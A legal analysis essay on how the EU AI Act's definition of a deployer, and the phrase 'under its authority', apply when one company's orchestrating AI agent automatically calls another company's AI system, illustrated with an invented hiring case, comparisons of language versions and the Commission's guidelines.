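# When a company's AI agent calls another AI system: the meaning of "under its authority" in the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer

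## The deployer definition and the problem of automated calls

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and governs how companies and public bodies may place AI systems on the Union market, put them into service and use them. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which developers build into AI systems. It does not cover military systems, systems made solely for scientific research or purely private use.

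The Act's requirements depend on the level of risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels. The highest covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring. The next covers high-risk systems, which companies may use only under strict conditions. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject to disclosure requirements, and the Act places little or no burden on the rest.

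### Providers and deployers

The Act assigns duties by role. Article 3(8) lists six kinds of "operator", including importers and distributors, but most duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system and brings it to market, and the deployer, who uses it.

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments. They did not change the definitions of provider and deployer. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that "develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", or has one developed. The provider must also place the system or model on the market, or put the system into service, "under its own name or trademark", whether or not anyone pays for it.

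Article 3(4) defines the deployer as "a natural or legal person, public authority ..." that is "using an AI system under its authority". A company cannot rely on the only exception, which covers use "in the course of a personal non-professional activity".

Article 3 does not explain "under its authority". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the phrase as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. This interpretation does not bind the courts. *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, places the deployer downstream of the provider, as the party that uses the system in practice.

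One company can be both provider and deployer. The European Commission gives the example of a firm that builds its own image generator and makes deep fakes with it. As provider, the firm must mark the output in a machine-readable form, and as deployer it must label the deep fakes so that people can see what they are. The same can happen with hiring software. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a guide from the law blog Data Protection Report, lists creating an agent to sift CVs among the steps that can turn an organisation into a provider.

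Other definitions in Article 3 are written for cases where a provider hands a system over to a deployer. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to the deployer for first use, or taking it into use oneself. "Instructions for use" are what the provider tells the deployer about the system's purpose and proper use. So these definitions depend on a recipient who knows it has received a system and can read the instructions. When one piece of software calls another, there may be no such handover.

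### How one agent calls another

An AI agent is software that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it. An orchestrating agent divides a task into steps and calls other software or AI systems to carry them out. It is usually built around a general-purpose AI model, which by itself only produces text or other output. Ordinary program code handles everything else, including the calls to other systems.

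A person or another program first gives the agent a goal. The agent's code passes the goal to the model, along with a list of available tools and a short description of each. The model generates a plan, or only the next step. If that step requires a tool, the model generates a structured request with the tool's name and the data to send. The code then sends the request over the network, often with a digital key that ties it to a customer's account.

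Each such request is a call, and the AI system that receives it is the called system. The called system returns a result, such as a score, a paragraph, or a yes or no. The code passes the result back to the model, which selects the next step. The model may repeat the call with new data, use a different tool, or act on the result, for instance by sending an email or changing a record. The called system may itself be an agent that makes further calls.

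None of this requires a person while it runs. Beforehand, people write the goal, switch the agent on and, in most set-ups, decide which tools it can reach. A developer can add a step at which an employee approves each call, but a company whose agent makes hundreds of calls in an afternoon has an obvious reason to leave that step out.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated answer on its help site for the Act, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually also has some form of interface. The rules for systems and models therefore apply to agents too. The Commission adds that its regulatory considerations on agents are "only preliminary at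 this stage".

That answer covers prohibited manipulation, transparency, high-risk classification and the duties of model providers, but not who deploys a system that somebody else's agent has called. Article 3(4) does not address this either, although the legislature did anticipate contact between AI systems in Article 3(13), which defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include misuse that results from interaction with "other AI systems".

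A footnote in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) announces separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, the series of companies between a system's developer and the people it affects. Those guidelines will not be binding either. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, and it does not appear to have ruled on the deployer definition yet.

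The agent itself is not the deployer. Article 3(4) covers people and organisations, and the word "agency" in its list means an official body, not an AI agent. The Act treats software as the thing a deployer uses. Excluding the agent is an inference from this wording, but a safe one, and it fits what the Commission has written elsewhere. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes the transparency guidelines as requiring agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Digital Fairness Act, a proposed consumer law, rests on a similar premise. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an agent that follows a consumer's instructions acts for that consumer. The agent therefore acts for a person or company, but it is harder to determine whether that person or company also has authority over every system the agent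 calls.

### An invented hiring case

In a hypothetical case, an employer established in the Union runs a hiring agent to draw up shortlists. For one vacancy, the hiring agent sends each of 400 applications to an outside vendor's CV-ranking agent, receives a score for each, and puts 12 people on the shortlist. No employee sees the calls, and the recruiter who opens the shortlist may not know that the ranking agent exists.

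Two of the roles are fairly clear. The vendor is the provider of the ranking agent because it developed the agent and offers it under its own name. This holds wherever the vendor is based, since the Act also covers providers abroad that place systems on the Union market. The employer is the deployer of the hiring agent because it runs the agent for its own recruitment, and it may also be its provider if it built the agent itself.

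The ranking agent is high-risk on any ordinary view. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk system. *Draft guidelines AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the employment category broadly. Where a system analyses applications in a way that may restrict access to jobs, they include both the analysis and the filtering. The agent would still be high-risk if the recruiter checked the 12 names. Data Protection Report quotes the Commission's position that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The Act lets a provider document why a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, but the assumption here is that the vendor has not done so.

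Who, then, is using the ranking agent, and under whose authority?

If the recruiter had opened the vendor's program herself, uploaded the 400 files and read off the scores, her employer would clearly be the deployer. The European Commission does not treat employees who work under a company's instructions and control as separate deployers, so she would not be one. If the employer had instead paid a recruitment firm for a shortlist, and the firm had ranked the candidates with software it chose itself, the firm would look like the user of that software, and the employer like a customer who bought a list of names.

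The invented case partly resembles each of these. The employer's own software sent the applications and acted on the scores, much as the recruiter would have done. But the ranking took place on the vendor's side, where the employer couldn't see it, much like ranking done at the recruitment firm.

The wording of the definition allows several answers. The employer may be the deployer because its agent made the calls for the employer's own hiring. The vendor may be the deployer, as well as the provider, because it runs the ranking agent and sells only the scores. Both may be deployers. Arguably, nobody is, if authority requires a human decision about this particular system and no human made one. That last reading would leave 388 rejected applicants with no deployer to turn to, which fits poorly with the law's aim of a high level of protection for fundamental rights. This is a reason to doubt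 the reading, but not enough to refute it.

Much may depend on how the hiring agent gained access to the ranking agent, which the case does not specify. An employee may have compared vendors, signed a contract and connected the service, or the hiring agent may have found it in an online directory and started using it.

The answer matters because a deployer has duties and can be fined for neglecting them. For a high-risk system, those duties include assigning competent people to oversee it and telling people when it is used in decisions about them. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most operator duties, and EUR 35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. An employer that wrongly believes it is not the deployer will assign nobody to oversee the ranking agent and tell the applicants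 nothing about it. But if every automated call made the caller a deployer, a company could owe duties for systems it has never heard of, and could hardly perform them.

### When the rules apply

The Act takes effect in stages, and the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rescheduled the stage that matters most for hiring. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated articles on timing, which set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the two new dates for high-risk systems.

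| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions, including Article 3(4); the duty to support staff's AI literacy; the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The general date of application, which covers the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material |
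| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in the listed areas, recruitment among them |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk duties for the listed areas would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The delay does not affect the definition of a deployer, which has applied since February 2025 and already determines who must comply with the bans on use and who must label deep fakes.

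A transitional rule in Article 111(2) narrows the high-risk stage further. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only once the system's design changes significantly. The exceptions are the prohibitions, which apply regardless, and systems intended for public authorities, which have a deadline of 2 August 2030. A vendor that launched its ranking agent in 2026 and never changed the design could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties, as could an employer that uses the agent. The rule's protection is doubtful for a vendor that replaces the underlying model every few months. The hiring case is simplest if set in 2028, with a ranking agent that came onto the market after the December 2027 date.

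## What is being used: a model, a component, a separate system or a service

Article 3(4) covers a company that is "using an AI system", so the question of authority arises only if there is an AI system and the company uses it. Not every call by an orchestrating agent meets both conditions. In most calls the agent simply sends a request and receives a result, but the request may go to a model, a part of the company's own software, another company's AI system, or a firm that does the work with its own AI.

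The word "agent" does not help to sort these cases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the draft technical standards use it as a legal category. The paper concludes that an agent's provider should start by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons, rather than by classifying its architecture. A company that runs an agent needs much of the same list, because it cannot work out its role towards a system without knowing that its agent calls that system.

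### What an agent can call

In the simplest case, an agent calls a bare general-purpose model. Suppose the employer in the hiring case has no outside ranking agent. Its hiring agent sends each CV to a model hosted by another company, with a written instruction to score the candidate from 1 to 10. A model by itself is not an AI system, because it lacks components such as an interface. The European Commission takes this point from recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble. On this view, the employer deploys only one system, the hiring agent, and the model is part of it. This does not disadvantage the rejected applicants, because the employer is plainly the deployer of the system that scored them.

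Commercial model services often include more than a model, such as web search, stored instructions or a filter for harmful output. Article 3(66) defines a "general-purpose AI system" as an AI system that is built on a general-purpose model and can do many kinds of task, both when people use it directly and when developers build it into another AI system. A model with enough added to it may meet that definition, and the hiring agent would then be calling a separate AI system. This matters because only AI systems, not models alone, can be classified as high-risk. In its draft guidelines on that classification, the European Commission regards a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

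The type of connection does not settle whether an agent is calling a model or a system. Agents usually reach outside software through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count an API among the ways of supplying an AI system, but developers sell access to bare models in the same way. If the API counted as an interface that turns a hosted model into a system, very little of the Act's distinction between models and systems would remain, since customers need some way to reach any hosted model.

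The employer could instead write its own ranking module and build it into the hiring agent. The agent's code would call the module much as it would call an outside service, but the call would never leave the employer's system. It is unclear whether the employer would then have one AI system or two. The module infers scores from CVs, so it could satisfy Article 3(1) by itself, and Article 3(66) confirms that developers can integrate one AI system into another. In a passage on open-source releases, the European Commission describes components as software, data, models, tools, services or processes for building into an AI system that are not AI systems themselves. This restates the distinction without explaining how to tell a component from an AI system.

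If the module was built in-house, it hardly matters whether the agent and the module count as one AI system or two, because the employer runs both for its own recruitment and would be the deployer of each. It matters more if the employer bought the module from a vendor that sells it as an AI system. Such a module comes with its own instructions for use, and the employer could not safely ignore them just because the module is now part of a larger system.

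The ranking agent in the original hiring case is a separately marketed AI system. It has a provider, a name, an intended purpose and instructions for use, and it meets the definition in Article 3(1) no matter who calls it. The vendor can supply it to others while keeping it on its own servers, because the European Commission treats access through an API or the cloud as supply, just like a download or a physical copy. For example, the Commission says a biometric identification system from outside the Union can reach the Union market when its provider offers online access through an API. The ranking agent is therefore a system the employer could be deploying, if the hiring agent's calls count as use.

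Finally, the hiring agent may order a shortlist from a recruitment firm that ranks the candidates with an AI system it chose itself. The firm uses the system, and the employer only buys the result. According to the transparency guidelines, those who receive AI-generated content "without having authority over the use of the AI system" that generated it are not deployers. The European Commission takes the same view of a company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI.

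The wording of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk areas, offers some further support. Its entries on public authorities also cover use "on behalf of" an authority, which the European Commission explains brings in private firms to which an authority outsources its work. Article 3(4) has no such phrase, which suggests that a company does not use a contractor's AI system merely by giving the contractor work. This inference is limited because the Commission does regard a company as the deployer if contractors operate a system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control.

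### Whether an automated call is use

The Act does not define "use". In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission interprets the word broadly to cover the use or deployment of a system at any time after the provider has placed it on the market or put it into service. It adds that use may include integrating a system "in the services and processes of the person(s) making use of" it, including as part of more complex systems, processes or infrastructure.

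The hiring agent's calls fit most of this description. The Commission sets no minimum length of use, so a call that takes one second can count as use. Recruitment is one of the employer's processes, and the ranking agent's scores determine which candidates pass one stage of it. The two agents together also make up a more complex system, in the ordinary sense of the words.

But "integration" suggests a lasting connection that somebody set up. An employee who connects the ranking agent to the hiring agent has integrated it. The word fits less well when the hiring agent finds the ranking agent in a directory, calls it for one vacancy and never calls it again. Those calls would have to count as use without integration, which the Commission's wording also allows. A bigger difficulty is that the passage presupposes a person who is using the system, so it helps to show that a call is use, but not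 whether the employer or the vendor is the user.

The Commission wrote the passage for Article 5, the list of banned practices, where a narrow meaning of "use" would make the bans easier to evade. For that article, the Commission also extends "use" to any misuse, foreseeable or not, that may amount to a banned practice. That extension may not apply to the rest of the Act. The broad basic meaning probably does, because the Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026 refer readers to the July 2025 version of its guidelines on prohibited practices for the concept of use.

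The transparency guidelines also address integration, in an example about a provider. A company offers a chatbot, an image generator or an AI agent to customers, including professional users who "may directly use the AI system". The Commission includes among them users who integrate the system into their existing processes and use it there without needing modifications or additional components. The Commission wrote the example to show that the company offering the system has the provider's duties, but the example also implies that a business that connects an unmodified system to its own process uses that system directly.

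The employer seems to be in this position, since its hiring agent sends applications to the vendor's unmodified ranking agent. The code the employer needed to connect the two probably does not take the case outside the example, even if it counts as an additional component, because it is on the employer's side and leaves the ranking agent unchanged. An employer that altered the ranking agent could in some circumstances become a provider.

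The example is imperfect authority for the hiring case because it concerns systems that converse with people or generate content, and a ranking agent that only returns scores may do neither. Still, it is hard to see why integrating an image generator should count as using it directly if integrating a ranking tool does not.

The way vendors supply these systems also supports the conclusion that an automated call counts as use. Article 3(10) defines making a system available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", and the Commission accepts that a provider can do this through an API. Developers create APIs so that other programs can call them, so automated calls are the ordinary way to use a system supplied in this form. It would be odd to count only the rare requests that an employee writes by hand as use.

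The European Commission's transparency guidelines exclude "backend machine-to-machine calls between AI systems" from Article 50(1) if the outputs are not intended to reach people. This exclusion does not affect whether the call counts as use, because Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with AI, and a call between two programs involves no person to inform. If anything, the phrase "between AI systems" supports treating the hiring agent and the ranking agent as separate systems.

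A further argument concerns what Article 3(4) leaves out. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines whether the Act covers AI that a developer makes available only within its own organisation. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Internal uses range from helping with small projects to, in future, running large parts of a developer's work autonomously. One route to coverage that the paper considers is Article 2(1)(b), which applies the Act to deployers established or located in the Union.

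That route depends on a wide reading of Article 3(4), which the wording supports. The definition does not restrict the type of use. Its only exception is for personal non-professional activity, and a single express exception usually implies that the legislature meant to include everything else. The definition also does not require a human at a screen, an audience outside the company or a system bought from someone else. Using a system through automated calls therefore does not take a company outside the definition.

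Several points count against this argument. Pistillo says it is an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, and that AI companies and researchers generally use the term more broadly than the Act defines "deployer". A company can therefore deploy a system in the everyday sense without being its deployer in law. Other parts of the Act do distinguish between types of activity. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before a system reaches the market.

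The comparison with automated calls is also imperfect. When a developer uses its own system internally, the developer is the only possible user. The ranking agent runs on the vendor's servers and answers the employer's calls, so the vendor and the employer are both possible users. Even if Article 3(4) covers every type of use, someone still has to determine which company is using the agent.

### Linked systems in the high-risk guidelines

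A passage in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026, might seem to imply that the hiring agent and the ranking agent are legally one system. If they were, the employer could hardly deploy one without the other. The passage, in the chapter on Annex III, concerns several AI systems that form part of a more complex one, where their combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission would have such a combination "treated as a single AI system for the purpose of high-risk classification". It also applies the principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as the linked actions or components together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

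The aim is to stop providers from escaping the high-risk rules by splitting a system up. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A vendor could divide its recruitment software into a program that sorts degrees into standard categories, another that compares CVs with the job description, and an agent that calls both. The sorting program might qualify for the exemption on its own, but under the draft it would lose the exemption if the arrangement as a whole influenced key aspects of the hiring decision. A preparatory function could keep the exemption if it were "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and did not supply outputs that materially influence the assessment of a candidate. A tool that schedules interviews after the selection is a plausible example.

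The European Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version of the guidelines yet. Its help page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes the text as a draft that was open for comment until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow. The newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* gives the end of 2026 as the adoption date.

Even if the draft were adopted unchanged, it would not make one company the deployer of every linked system. The European Commission limits the draft to whether a system is high-risk and promises further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. The law firm Arthur Cox notes the same limit in its summary, writing that the combination counts as one system "for classification purposes".

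Classification and deployer status also depend on different facts. A provider has to classify its system by its intended use before the system reaches the market, and the European Commission notes that the system need not be in use. A ranking agent with no customers is still high-risk, even though it may not have a deployer yet. It may later have a hundred deployers, because a hundred employers can use the same product. Counting the hiring agent and the ranking agent as one system would therefore not settle whether the employer, the vendor or both use it.

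It would be strange if a link between systems were enough to make a company the deployer of all of them. The vendor would become a deployer of the employer's hiring agent just by answering its calls, and the employer would become a deployer of any translation tool that the ranking agent called.

The single-system rule may not fit the hiring case. The draft refers to a "combined intended purpose", and under Article 3(12) a system's provider defines its intended purpose. If one vendor sells both agents as a package, the combined purpose is easy to find in the vendor's documents. If the agents come from unconnected companies, perhaps nobody defined a purpose for the combination, and the draft does not specify whose documents would count.

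The rule does weaken an employer's defence that it uses only the hiring agent, if the employer deliberately connected the two agents and the ranking agent's scores determine who reaches the shortlist. But that defence would be hard to argue even without a rule on classification, because the ranking agent would play the same part in the employer's recruitment.

### Access to a system or purchase of a result

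Calling another company's AI system is harder to distinguish from ordering a result from a firm that uses one. The Act has no test for this distinction, and the data exchanged can be identical. In both cases, the hiring agent may send 400 applications and receive a list.

One recruitment example in the European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines describes a tool that searches social media, job boards and CV databases for candidates. The Commission writes that a recruitment agency "deploys" the tool. The agency's recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, technical skills and education, and the tool produces a shortlist. The example does not mention the employers who will eventually hire the candidates. The Commission wrote the example to illustrate classification, so the word "deploys" deserves little weight, but it fits the idea that the party entering the criteria is the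 user. Jones Walker similarly writes that in advertising, a brand that selects the tools, sets parameters or directs the use of AI is likely a deployer.

In practice, a company can look at who determines the inputs, the criteria and the settings, and at what it receives.

| Sign | Access to a system | Purchase of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's agent selects the data for each call and can change them and call again | The customer hands over material for a job, and the firm decides what to put into its software |
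| Criteria | The system applies the criteria that the customer's agent sends | The customer describes what it wants, and the firm turns this into criteria |
| Settings | The customer can adjust the system, for example by setting a cut-off score or excluding certain data | The firm controls the settings and can replace the software without asking the customer |
| Delivery | The customer's agent receives the output of each call and decides what to do with it | The customer receives a finished piece of work, such as a shortlist |

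The inputs are the weakest sign, because an employer that goes to a recruitment firm may also hand over applications. Criteria and settings are a stronger sign, because they determine what the system does with each candidate. But every client of a recruitment firm describes the sort of person it wants, so it matters whether that description goes straight into the system or the firm interprets it first. If the hiring agent sends "at least five years' experience, fluent German" and the ranking agent applies exactly that, the employer has set the criteria, but the firm has set them if one of its consultants reads the same words and decides that four years will do.

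A recruitment firm may also automate this step by having its own agent read the employer's description and set the criteria, so that no consultant exercises any judgement. The employer still seems to be buying a result, because the firm determines how its agent interprets such requests and which ranking software it uses, and the employer controls neither.

The hiring case is closer to access because the hiring agent sends the applications, receives a separate score for each and reduces the list to 12 itself. The argument for access would be stronger if the employer could use its vendor account to change how much each qualification counts, and weaker if the vendor kept its criteria fixed and secret and returned only 12 names.

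Some services will fall in between. A vendor's system may accept a CV from any customer's program and return a score calculated by a fixed method, so that the customer controls only the inputs. The vendor's documents can then help show who uses the system. If the vendor markets the ranking agent as a tool for employers and addresses the instructions for use to them, it has supplied a system for others to use. If it sells only scores and reserves the system for its own staff, it has arguably put the system into service for its own use, which would make it both provider and deployer.

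These documents are not conclusive, however, because the vendor writes them and could rename its product a "shortlisting service" without changing the software. If the description conflicts with what the software does, the software is the better evidence. An employer that can change the criteria and the cut-off score has access to a system, whatever the vendor calls the product.

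## The words "under its authority" and the Commission's interpretation

Even if the hiring agent's calls count as the employer using the ranking agent, the employer is its deployer only if that use is "under its authority". None of the 68 definitions in Article 3 of the Act as adopted explains authority in this sense. Terms such as "market surveillance authority" refer to official bodies.

### What the words can mean

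In ordinary English, "authority" can mean the power to direct, as when a manager has authority over a team. It can mean permission, as when a clerk opens the safe on the manager's authority. Its meaning is also close to responsibility, because whoever has the power to direct something usually has to answer for it.

It makes little sense to read "authority" as permission that the company has received, because a firm that used stolen login details to access an AI system for ranking job candidates would then escape every deployer duty. Permission that the company gives makes more sense. A recruiter whose employer allows her to use a program uses it under the employer's authority. But this is hardly different from a power to direct, since only someone who can direct the use can permit it.

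If authority is a power to direct, the English phrase "using an AI system under its authority" is ambiguous about what the company must be able to direct. "Under its authority" may describe the system, in which case the company needs power over the system itself, or it may describe the using, in which case power over the use is enough.

The hiring case could depend on whether "authority" means power over the system or power over its use. The employer has little power over the ranking agent, because it runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor can change it or switch it off. The employer has much more power over the use, because it can decide which applications, if any, go to the ranking agent and what its own agent does with the scores.

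### Five language versions

The Act exists in all 24 official EU languages, and the non-English versions remove some of the ambiguity. The Spanish wording below comes from the Official Journal. Ukrow's legal commentary, *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2025), reprints the German text of Article 3 and the related recitals. The Dutch phrase also appears in *Gids AI-verordening*, a Dutch guide to the Act.

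| Language | Name for the deployer | Phrase in Article 3(4) | Literal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | deployer | under its authority | |
| French | déployeur | sous sa propre autorité | under its own authority |
| Spanish | responsable del despliegue | bajo su propia autoridad | under its own authority |
| German | Betreiber | in eigener Verantwortung | on its own responsibility |
| Dutch | gebruiksverantwoordelijke | onder eigen verantwoordelijkheid | under its own responsibility |

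In the English text, "under its authority" could describe either the AI system or the use of it, and the Spanish has the same word order and the same ambiguity. The German and Dutch versions place the phrase directly before the verb "uses", and the French version places it between "using" and "an AI system". In all three, the phrase describes the use. An employer can therefore meet this part of the definition without controlling the vendor's servers, as long as it has authority over its own use of the ranking agent.

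The French, Spanish, German and Dutch versions also include a word for "own", which the English lacks. The word distinguishes the deployer from somebody who uses a system on another's authority, such as an employee. A system can still have more than one deployer, because two companies can each use it on their own authority.

The most obvious difference is that the French and Spanish definitions refer to authority, and the German and Dutch ones to responsibility. A company that directed every use of a system, but had a contract making the vendor responsible, could try to argue that it was not the deployer under the Dutch definition, even if it accepted that it was under the French one.

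The division is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The German version refers to responsibility in the article, but Recital 13, which repeats the definition in the Act's preamble, has "unter ihrer Befugnis", and "Befugnis" means a power or an entitlement to act. The Spanish version defines the deployer by its authority but calls it "responsable del despliegue", the party responsible for the deployment.

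The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) follows the same pattern. Its English version refers to people who may process personal data "under the direct authority" of a company, and its German version has "unter der unmittelbaren Verantwortung". Translators had already used "Verantwortung" for "authority", so its use in the AI Act need not reflect a different idea. Some differences between language versions are also simply mistakes. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a correction to the German text of the AI Act, replaces wording in recital 177, among other things.

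The Court of Justice settles such differences between language versions by looking to the purpose and general scheme of the rules, as it held in *Bouchereau* (case 30/77) in 1977. It does not count languages or prefer the English. In *CILFIT* (case 283/81), a 1982 judgment on when a national court may treat the meaning of Union law as obvious, the Court held that all language versions are equally authentic and that interpreting a provision involves comparing them. It added that legal terms may have a different meaning in Union law than in national law, and that courts must read each provision in its context and in the light of Union law as a whole, including its objectives.

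This method favours a meaning of Article 3(4) that fits both groups of languages. A company that decides for itself how to use a system, and therefore has to answer for that use, acts both under its own authority and on its own responsibility. The Act's protective purpose counts against letting a company choose between the two, because a company that directs a system's use could then avoid being the deployer by adding a clause that disclaims responsibility. No court appears to have applied the method to this phrase, so this reading is an inference.

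### From "user" to "deployer"

The phrase "under its authority" is older than the term "deployer". The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act (in Spanish, *Propuesta de Reglamento del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo*) defined a "user" as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", with the same exception for personal non-professional activity. The European Parliament changed "user" to "deployer" in its negotiating position of June 2023, and the final Act kept the change.

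Recital 13 suggests why "user" was a poor name for the deployer. It repeats the definition and adds that the use of a system may affect persons other than the deployer. An applicant who answers a recruitment chatbot's questions is a user in everyday speech, but under the Act she is a person affected by the chatbot, and the employer using it has a deployer's duties.

A recital in the 2021 proposal described the user slightly differently, as the person or body "under whose authority the AI system is operated". On this wording, one party can operate the system while another has authority over it, which would suit a system that a company's software calls without any employee involved. Recital 13 of the final Act instead refers to a body "using" the system. A company could argue that the legislature narrowed the definition and that a deployer must now use the system itself.

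The argument is weak. The proposal used both wordings for the same party, so the Commission evidently saw no difference between them. It still mixes them. In its transparency guidelines of July 2026, it refers to a legal person "under whose authority the system is used" when it explains why a company's employees are not deployers themselves. In any case, a company can only use a system through a person or a program.

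The drafting history is less helpful on the meaning of "authority". The new name, "deployer", made it clearer who was not meant, but the legislature never explained what power or responsibility a deployer must have. The Commission did so only after the Act was in force.

### The Commission's two definitions

The European Commission first interpreted the phrase in February 2025, in paragraph 17 of its guidelines on prohibited practices. It addressed the phrase again in July 2026, in paragraph 12 of the transparency guidelines.

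| Element | February 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to deploy | "assuming responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" | The same |
| Manner of use | Responsibility "over the manner of its actual use" | Responsibility for the manner of actual use, "including its outputs" |
| Technical control | Not mentioned | Not always necessary, if the deployer decides for what purposes and how to use the system |
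| Settings named | None | "decentralised workflows and group corporate structures" |

Because the first two rows are joined by "and", it seems that a company must take responsibility for both the decision to deploy the system and the way it is then used. A consultant who persuades an employer to adopt the ranking agent and then leaves may have shaped the decision to deploy it but has no part in how the employer uses it.

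In the February 2025 definition, "the manner of its actual use" most naturally covered the data a company enters, the settings it selects and when it runs the system. The addition of outputs extends the definition to what happens after the system runs. In the hiring case, this strengthens the argument that the employer is the deployer, because the employer's agent receives the 400 scores and reduces the list to 12.

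The addition is probably due in part to the subject of the July 2026 guidelines. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deep fakes and certain AI-generated texts, so their duties under that provision mainly concern the output. But handling an output does not by itself give a company authority, since the Commission excludes those who merely receive or pass on AI-generated content.

In its July 2026 wording, the Commission writes that authority "does not necessarily require technical control over the operation of the AI system". This rules out, as a general objection, the argument that nobody can be responsible for how a system is used without being able to see inside it or change it. The February 2025 definition did not require technical control either, but a company could still have made that argument. If it were accepted, the employer would have no authority over a ranking agent on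 the vendor's servers, and very few customers of online AI services would be deployers.

Under the Commission's interpretation, technical control is unnecessary only if "the deployer takes the decision" about the system's purposes and how it is used. By "the deployer", the Commission must mean the company whose status is in doubt, since otherwise the condition would assume that the company is a deployer. The wording resembles the GDPR's definition of a controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, although the Commission does not mention the GDPR here.

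It seems to follow that technical control without decisions about the system's use is insufficient, though the Commission does not say so. A vendor controls the system's operation without deciding on its use if it keeps the ranking agent running but has no say in which applicants the agent ranks or for which vacancy. The words "not necessarily" leave some room for cases in which technical control does matter, but the Commission gives no example.

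The Commission does not define decentralised workflows or group structures. A decentralised workflow is presumably one in which several teams, companies or tools each do part of the work and nobody supervises the whole. An orchestrating agent that calls several outside systems would fit. But the Commission may not have had agents in mind, since it goes on to discuss "complex content production and distribution value chains", which sounds more like advertising and the media.

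According to the same passage, a deployer in such a chain should take proportionate measures to make sure that the audience sees its label on a deep fake, for example through contract terms with the companies that distribute the content. The deployer remains responsible for labelling even though somebody else operates the website or channel. By analogy, the employer could not deny having authority over its use of the ranking agent simply by showing that another company runs part of the process. The analogy goes no further than that, because the Commission is discussing a company that is already a deployer.

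In a group of companies, a parent may select an AI system and a subsidiary may run its servers, while a second subsidiary uses it to recruit staff. Under the July 2026 definition, running the servers does not determine whether a company is a deployer. If the parent orders every subsidiary to rank candidates with the system and sets the cut-off score, there is a strong case that the parent is a deployer, even if none of its staff open the program. If the parent only negotiates a discount and leaves the rest to the recruiting subsidiary, the subsidiary decides for what purposes and how to use the system. The Commission's mention of group structures allows either outcome without favouring one.

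### Whether the definition is circular

Both of the Commission's definitions rely on the words "assuming responsibility", which can mean several things. The definition explains nothing under one of those meanings.

If "assuming responsibility" means having a legal duty, the test is circular, because under the Act a company has a deployer's duties because it is a deployer. Suppose the employer wants to know whether it must assign somebody to oversee the ranking agent. It must if it is the deployer, and it is the deployer if it uses the agent under its authority. It has authority if it has assumed responsibility. If that means having a duty to oversee the agent, the employer would need to know whether it has the duty before it could work out whether it is the deployer.

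The definition would not be circular if authority depended on responsibility under other laws. An employer is responsible for discrimination in its recruitment whatever software it uses, so it could be said to have authority over any AI system that contributes to that recruitment. But this reading conflicts with the Commission's example of the company that leaves an advertisement to an agency. That company may well be liable under consumer law if the advertisement misleads people, yet the Commission does not regard it as a deployer.

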